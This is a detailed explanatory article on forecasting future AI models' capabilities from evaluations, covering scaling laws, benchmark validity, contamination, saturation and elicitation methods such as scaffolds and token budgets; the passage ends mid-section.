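# Forecasting future AI models from capability evaluations

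## What it means to forecast a model from evaluations

Forecasting from capability evaluations means testing today's AI models to estimate what future models will be able to do. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then produce text, write computer code or, with the right software around them, take actions on a computer. A capability is something a model can do when people use it well, which is often more than it does in ordinary use. An evaluation tests for a capability, usually with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is a set of tasks that stays fixed so that people can compare models on it.

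Developers have the most immediate use for such forecasts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large training run costs so much that a developer can usually afford it only once, so the model's size and data have to be settled beforehand. Safety teams want to know which dangerous abilities to prepare for, and some developers decide in advance which test result will trigger stronger safeguards. Governments also need time to prepare. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) mentions investors as well as policymakers who must plan for models that could deceive people or help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, includes capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

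### From training to a test score

Developers build a current model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers train the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs such as a correct answer in mathematics or working code. Finally, they put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so it can work through a long task.

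The same model can score quite differently on an evaluation with a better prompt, a web browser, ten attempts instead of one, or some extra training on similar tasks. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and a score reported without describing the elicitation is hard to compare with others. Even careful scores are limited by what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap", where systems often do better in tests before release than in real conditions.

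The stages matter because the best-understood forecasting formula covers only pretraining. Earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than a score

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their losses with one formula, the basic scaling law:

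L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the losses of finished runs. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run, is about 6 × N × D.

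With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the formula becomes L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849. The table applies it to three models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this ratio as a rule of thumb for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
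| 700 million | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 0.406 | 0.528 | 2.63 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.81 |

The middle row has the size and data of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.11, since most of the remaining loss is the floor E. The exact figures may be somewhat off, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis, found that the published constants differ from the best fit by far more than chance would explain.

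Loss is well suited to extrapolation because it averages over a huge number of small predictions, so a model that improves slightly on many of them has a slightly lower loss, with no threshold to pass. Extrapolations of loss can still be inaccurate. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute and tried to predict runs with up to 50 times more. The formula had described the full dataset well, but its predictions for the held-out runs were clearly worse. Their own loss model, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes per update, predicted loss better than the formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

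A task score usually has a threshold. Suppose that on a question with four options, a small model puts 20 percent of its probability on the right option and 40 percent on the most tempting wrong one, while a larger model puts 30 percent on the right option and 45 percent on the wrong one. The loss on the right answer drops from 1.61 to 1.20, but both models choose the wrong option and score zero. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice tests to this probability on wrong options, which can be only partly inferred from the probability of the right answer.

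*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no usable trend. Some of this variation comes from the test setup. Scores on one common-sense quiz scaled erratically in one research group's experiments and cleanly in another's, and the two setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one collection of tasks under one setup, and a forecaster has to check the specific task being forecast. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first predict a model's loss on a task from its size, then predict its score from that loss.

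### The GPT-4 predictions of 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early attempt to forecast both quantities. To forecast the loss, OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law in compute plus a constant floor. Compute alone can replace N and D when a training recipe ties the two together. The team made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results, and it closely matched the model's final loss on an internal codebase.

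The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. OpenAI worked with the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems shrinks as a power of compute:

−average[log(pass rate)] = α × C^−k

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the small models. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

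This forecast succeeded, but on a restricted set of problems. The method needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from attempts that all fail. It therefore leaves out problems that a model would need a new ability to solve. OpenAI also gave a counterexample, a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which performance had fallen as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

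Marin, a project that releases its models openly, has since repeated the loss forecast at a scale outsiders can inspect. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, registered the forecast in advance, and came within 0.2 percent. That is a very good forecast, even though the loss curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a larger one in compute. At the middle row of the table above, a 0.2 percent error in loss corresponds to about 12 percent of the training budget.

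### Four gaps between the tested model and the future one

GPT-4 and Marin's model were both **larger models from the same recipe** as the runs used to forecast them. Scaling laws are suited to this kind of forecast, and they depend on the recipe staying the same. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) explains that the models typically have to share an architecture and a distribution of training data and differ only in size and amount of training, which a developer can arrange. The data matter especially, because models with equal loss tend to have similar capabilities only while the pretraining data stay the same, a condition that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) stress in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

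A forecaster may instead ask about **the same model after further training**. If that training is more text prediction, an extended scaling law can forecast the loss. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) compares such laws, which account for both the tokens used in the original pretraining and the tokens used afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a model for success on tasks, so the loss on ordinary text may not reflect what the model gains. The practical approach then is to give the current model a modest amount of the planned training, test it at several points, and extrapolate from the results.

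**Another developer's model** is harder to forecast because outsiders seldom know N, D or the recipe. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute. Outsiders do have benchmark scores, and models from different developers are often tested on some of the same benchmarks. This overlap makes it possible to place the models on one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. The result is a capability index, which gives each model one number. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one, and its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) attributes the index's success to the high correlation between benchmark scores, even across different subjects. The weakness of this approach is that the scores Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds for different models, so a model can score higher just because its scaffold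 is better.

For **a model released at a later date**, perhaps by a company that has not started work on it, forecasters may have no recipe and no scores. They then plot a measure of capability against time and extend the line. The measure can be a capability index or a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research group METR publishes time horizons, and their logarithm closely tracked Epoch AI's capability index until the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing why models improve, but they have to assume that compute, data and methods will together keep producing gains at the same pace. The trend cannot show in advance when those gains will stop or speed up.

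Many practical questions involve several of these gaps at once. For example, a ministry may ask what any company's models will be able to do in eighteen months. That forecast has to account for other developers, new recipes, more post-training and a later date, so the ministry should expect a much wider range of answers than a developer gets for its own next training run.

### A forecast that people can check

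"The next model will be much better at programming" cannot turn out wrong. A forecast that can has to name the test, the elicitation that the testers may use, and the date or training compute of the model, and it has to attach probabilities to a range of results. The following statement, with invented figures, does so for a developer's own next model:

> We will finish pretraining model M by 30 June 2027, with between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the same data mixture as our pilot runs. Within 30 days of the end of post-training, our evaluation team will give M version 2 of our private set of 200 software tasks. M will work in our standard scaffold, with a terminal and no internet access. It will have one attempt of at most 2 million tokens per task, and we will not train it on similar tasks. Its score is the percentage of tasks on which its code passes every hidden test. Our current model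 scores 41 percent under these conditions. Our median forecast for M is 62 percent. We give an 80 percent chance of a score between 48 and 74 percent, and a 4 percent chance of a score of 80 percent or more. This forecast is void if the compute or the data mixture changes.

The limits on attempts and tokens matter because a team that quietly allowed ten attempts could make a wrong forecast look right. With one attempt and no extra training, the forecast covers only M's performance under routine testing. A safety team worried about what a determined user could get out of M would write a second forecast with far more generous elicitation. The separate figure for 80 percent or more is useful to the same team, because an unlikely high score may matter more to them than the median. Registering the statement before the run ends, as OpenAI and Marin did with theirs, keeps the forecaster from adjusting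 it to early results.

A forecast's range needs as much care as its median, because a single fitted curve can be misleading. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two scaling laws that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit to synthetic data. Extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the training runs, the two differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of training runs, curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146, though part of that spread came from the procedure's failure to find the best fit. A forecaster who reports only one of these curves has chosen it more or less arbitrarily. The spread also grows with the length of the extrapolation, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates, so an interval that suits a tenfold extrapolation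 will be too narrow for a thousandfold one.

Recording a simple baseline beside a forecast makes the forecast easier to judge. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict training runs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 received the configuration and first fifth of a pretraining run, and gave medians and 80 percent intervals for eight targets. The medians missed by 0.045 on average. Repeating the last observed loss missed by 1.24, but that baseline is easy to beat because the loss curve nearly always falls. The same model given only the loss curve was a more informative baseline, and it missed by 0.58, so most of the accuracy on this run depended on knowing the configuration. All eight results fell inside the intervals, where one would expect six or seven. The intervals may have been a little wide, but eight targets from a single run are too few to tell.

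## Choosing a test and checking what it measures

An accurate forecast of a score on 200 software tasks is useful only if the tasks relate to the capability people care about. Choosing a test therefore starts with the question the forecast is meant to answer. Epoch AI points out that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a math problem, while people who wonder whether AI can do their job are asking about messy, open-ended work. A forecast of bug-fixing scores mostly doesn't answer their question.

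*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability it is meant to measure), a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key. Forecasters extrapolate the metric, but readers will use the forecast to draw conclusions about the phenomenon.

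### Five kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Researchers can check such claims by assessing content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity.

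A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability. The AIME, a mathematics exam that many AI developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

Convergent and discriminant validity depend on correlations between tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that score above average on one should also score above average on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, the scores may reflect only a general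 tendency to do well on benchmarks.

Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI models because nearly all their scores rise together. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, or companies may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each. The difference matters to forecasters because, if the second explanation is right, one benchmark will stop predicting another as soon as companies neglect one of the subjects.

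Predictive validity matters most for forecasting. It is the degree to which a score predicts performance on something else or at a later time, and it can be measured directly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) uses the scores of 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Amin left out one developer at a time, fitted a line to the other models, and used it to predict the omitted developer's science scores from its coding scores. The average error was 9.2 points across the four developers with enough models. Coding scores clearly help predict science scores, but not accurately enough to rank the leading models, since the science scores of the top five coding models spanned only 9.1 points.

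### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how well researchers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model reduced those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the percentages they report are approximate.

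| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Takes some or all items from whatever data was easy to get | 39.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

In the review, 47.8 percent of the definitions that authors gave were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks with that label may measure different things. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and its coverage ends before most current tests of long, tool-using work appeared.

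The review recommends that benchmark designers define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse. It also recommends that they plan for test items leaking into training data, report uncertainty, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures that ability.

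The advice about other skills matters especially for forecasts. Of the benchmarks, 21.1 percent require answers in a structured format. If early models fail because they get the format wrong, part of the upward trend comes from better formatting, and that part will end once models master the format. A forecaster can check for this by reading a sample of failed answers and counting how many failed because the model lacked the ability being tested.

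### Separating ability from model size

Correlations between benchmarks are hard to interpret partly because bigger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns tried to separate the effect of size from other causes of correlation, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles in logic, language and common sense.

The method builds on latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores. These models assume that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the scores on many tests. Kearns adds model size as an influence on each ability. For a model with n parameters, the equations are roughly:

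ability k = w_k × log(n) + r_k

adjusted score on task i = sum over all k of (L_ik × ability k) + e_i

w_k is the rate at which ability k grows with size, and r_k is how far a model is above or below what its size predicts. L_ik is how strongly task i depends on ability k. The error e_i covers anything specific to the task, such as confusing wording.

The adjusted score is log[(s − c)/(1 − s)], apart from constants, where s is the share of correct answers and c is the share a model would get by guessing. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25, and a score of 62.5 percent, halfway between guessing and perfection, becomes zero. The adjustment allows for scores flattening out near the top, so going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.77, while going from 62.5 to 67.5 percent adds 0.27.

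Kearns compared this model with two others. The first, an ordinary factor model fitted to unadjusted scores without model size, produced one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared and correlated with size. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. But the second comparison model, which used adjusted scores and no size term, gave nearly the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the adjustment, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding the size term improved the two measures that weigh fit against complexity and slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

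The second rival, observational scaling laws, also summarises many scores in a few numbers, but does not account for errors specific to one task. To compare predictions, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80 percent of models on the hidden task to predict the scores of the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error, on the adjusted scale, was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. But both beat size alone on all 19 tasks, so a forecaster with scores on related tests should use them. Kearns's model also needs parameter counts, which outsiders often lack.

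### Leaked items, wrong answers and noise

A benchmark is contaminated when its items, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues cite a test with new questions similar to GSM8K's, on which models scored significantly lower than on GSM8K, probably because they had been trained on the originals. Contamination can also distort a trend, because later models may have been trained on more of the test than earlier ones.

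One way to check for contamination is to test the model on items newer than its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months. A lower score on such a version suggests contamination only if the new items are about as hard as the old ones.

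Another check compares a model's scores on items its developer could see with its scores on items the developer could not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Contamination would produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see, but with so few problems, the gap was not statistically significant.

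Errors in an answer key lower the best models' scores most, because those models find more of the right answers that the key rejects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62 percent on the old version. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore still usable for comparing models, but misleading for forecasting how high scores would go.

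Even a test with perfect items is noisy if it has too few of them. Suppose a model would succeed on half of all tasks of some kind, and the test is a random sample of 200. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. About 95 percent of such tests would give the model between 43 and 57 percent.

Suppose two models score 3 points apart. If each was tested on a separate sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, and two equally capable models would differ by 3 points or more over half the time. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the noise. If their results differ on 20 percent of the tasks, the standard error is √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, which is still larger than the gap. The test would need about 900 tasks to reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, which would make a 3-point gap reasonable evidence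 of a difference.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A test also becomes uninformative when models score near its floor or ceiling. If a model solves none of 68 problems, its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from zero to about 4 percent, and the score doesn't show how close the model came to solving any of them. Once a model solves every problem, the test can't measure further improvement.

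Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores bunch together below that level, they call it stagnation, and a new kind of model may separate the field again. Their index uses the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

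saturation = exp[−(gap/standard error of the gap)²]

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study scored at least 0.7, which it classes as high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, the study treats a test with n items as if it had only √n. On a 1,000-item test where the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 86 percent, this method gives an index of 0.79, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.0005. Switching between the two methods leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, out of five. The index also ignores how close the scores are to the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

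Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, although the formula for saturation partly produces the link with size. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to show whether keeping a benchmark private helps. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to use more or harder items, refresh them regularly, and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark.

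### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5 to 97.6 percent

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. Its problems are original and at research level, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. The standard errors below use the formula above.

| Model | Version | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% | 3 points |
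| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% (6 of 48) | 5 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% (18 of 48) | 7 points |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | corrected | 88% (36 of 41) | 5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | corrected | 97.6% (40 of 41) | 2 points |

Small differences between low scores meant little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs with different software around it, and eight different problems across both runs. The later rise is far too large to be noise, though part of the jump from 38 to 88 percent came from the corrected answers. Anyone fitting a trend would first have to rescore the older models on the corrected version.

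Corrections to a test can also affect forecasts. Earlier in 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year. Under the market's rules, an updated version of the test of comparable difficulty would replace the original, so traders had to allow for corrections to the test as well as progress in the models.

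The percentages also can't show whether mathematical ability grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. *General capability* raises the possibility that benchmark scores only rank models, without measuring the distances between them. Gaining ten points may require only a small improvement in ability if many problems are of similar difficulty, but a large one if the next problems are much harder.

The successor, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so scores no longer depend on an answer key that could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems, or 3 percent. This test can become less useful in a different way, because people and other AI systems keep solving its problems, and later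 models may train on the published solutions. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 solved problems and compares the solution dates with each model's training cutoff. As of late October, every model it had tested had a cutoff before the first solution.

Registering two tests is safer for a forecast a year or more ahead. The current model should score somewhere in the middle on one, so that the trend is measurable, and near the floor on the other, so that there is still room for scores to rise if progress is fast.

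### When leaderboards stop separating models

Amin proposes two things to measure once the top scores on a benchmark bunch together. One is how far a model departs from the usual relation between two benchmarks. Across the 34 models, the fitted line was

expected GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same on coding, at 80.8 and 79.6 percent, but on science Opus scored 3.5 points above the line and Sonnet 13.1 points below it. Amin treats gaps of more than 10 points from the line as a sign that a developer has shifted its emphasis, and recommends further tests. That threshold is low for such scattered data, since the line's 95 percent prediction interval is 16.2 points either way. Test conditions also matter, since GPT-5.4's position relative to the line moved by 7.8 points when it had more computation for each answer.

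The other measure is a ratio for deciding when to change benchmarks. Amin divides the spread of the top five scores on the old benchmark by the spread on a newer one, and suggests switching when the result is below 0.2. For SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and GPQA, the ratio was 1.3/9.1, or 0.14, so SWE-bench no longer separated the top models. For GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, it was 0.34, so GPQA was still useful.

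The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can't distinguish a real ceiling from a temporary plateau. Amin's data end in March 2026, when the best coding scores were about 81 percent. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 percent, so a forecaster who had dropped SWE-bench because of the ratio would have missed a gain of more than six points. The items that all the leading models fail are worth checking before retiring a benchmark. If the answer key is right and the tasks are possible, a better model can still score higher than the rest.

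## Finding out how much a current model can do

A forecast starts from what today's model can do, so a measurement that is too low makes the forecast too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can solve 60 percent of a set of tasks when people use it well, but solves only 40 percent in a hurried test with a plain prompt. Suppose also that the log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)], rise by 1 each year. A forecaster who starts from 40 percent will predict 64 percent in a year, and one who starts from 60 percent will predict 80 percent. The starting points differ by 0.81 in log-odds, or almost ten months of progress, so a forecast based on the hurried test will put every later milestone almost ten months too late.

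To close this gap, evaluators can improve the prompt, add tools and a scaffold, allow more thinking time, allow repeated attempts, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. These methods are listed in rough order of cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They estimated how much training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent as much as the original training. Those figures describe much weaker models than today's.

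### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A prompt can include instructions, worked examples and a description of the expected answer. It is easy to change, but a good prompt for one model may be poor for the next. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a bare question, a simple request to reason step by step, and an elaborate prompt with extra constraints. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88, 93 and 97 percent with the three prompts, and the newer GPT-5 scored 97, 99 and 97. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 2.36 percentage points lower with the elaborate prompt than with the simple request. An evaluator who reuses the best prompt for an older model may therefore underestimate what a newer one can do.

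Tools and scaffolds can make a much larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). A scaffold also has to suit the model. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues gave eight models with only pretraining a simple system prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. Their average success rate on a test of tool use rose from 5.6 to 15.6 percent, but post-trained models did worse with the same scaffold.

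Often the most useful way to improve a scaffold is to read failed attempts and look for obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. OpenAI explained some puzzling scores on ARC-AGI-3 this way. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out for itself, and the model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, and wrote only a sixth as many tokens, when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories.

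### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports scores for two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other setup, the "provider adapter", lets a model use the memory features its developer built.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
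| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The setup can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the standard setup with 81.2 percent, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7 percent on a different setup, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent.

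GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter even though its best run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. On the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort setting. Much of the extra thinking on the standard setup probably made up for lost memory.

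OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its own products use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both have a point, because they want to know different things. The adapter score of 100 percent is the better estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's capability, since the adapter relies on features that OpenAI already offers to customers. But the adapter scores can no longer show progress. They rose by 0.1 points from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, while the standard score rose by 7.6. A forecaster can still fit a trend to the standard scores, as long as they don't treat those scores as the most the models can do.

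### Tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another

An evaluator who tries many prompts and scaffolds and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability. Suppose twenty scaffolds each give a model a true success rate of 40 percent, and the evaluator tries all of them on the same 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 6.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 53 percent on average, just by luck. In practice, the errors will be partly correlated because the scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, which will reduce the inflation but not eliminate it.

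The remedy is to divide the tasks at random before starting. The evaluator uses one part, the development set, to study failures, adjust prompts, add tools and choose a scaffold. The evaluator then freezes the scaffold, runs it once on the other part, the test set, and reports that score. If the evaluator changes the scaffold after a disappointing test score, they need new tasks for the next test.

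Someone who has watched a model fail at a task may put a hint for that task into the prompt, perhaps without noticing. Testing the prompt on new tasks guards against this, because a hint that helps on only one task will not raise the score on others. The ARC-AGI-3 settings passed a test of this kind. OpenAI demonstrated them on the public games, and ARC Prize then found a large gain for GPT-6 Astra on a separate, semi-private set.

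### More thinking time

Models can use extra computation at test time to reason for longer, try out ideas with their tools and correct mistakes. Evaluators usually limit this computation with a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of increasing this budget. It tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on five benchmarks, giving them all the same simple scaffold, which summarised long histories and let the models submit new answers.

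| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

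The gains for the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, since the study used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A fixed budget can distort the trend as well as the starting point. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Across the benchmarks, newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and they did not consistently need fewer tokens. If newer models make better use of a large budget, a test with a small budget will miss part of the progress between generations, and a line through its scores will be too flat. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same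 budget.

To see whether the budget is still limiting the score, the study compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth at the limit = [score(full budget) − score(half budget)]/log10(2)

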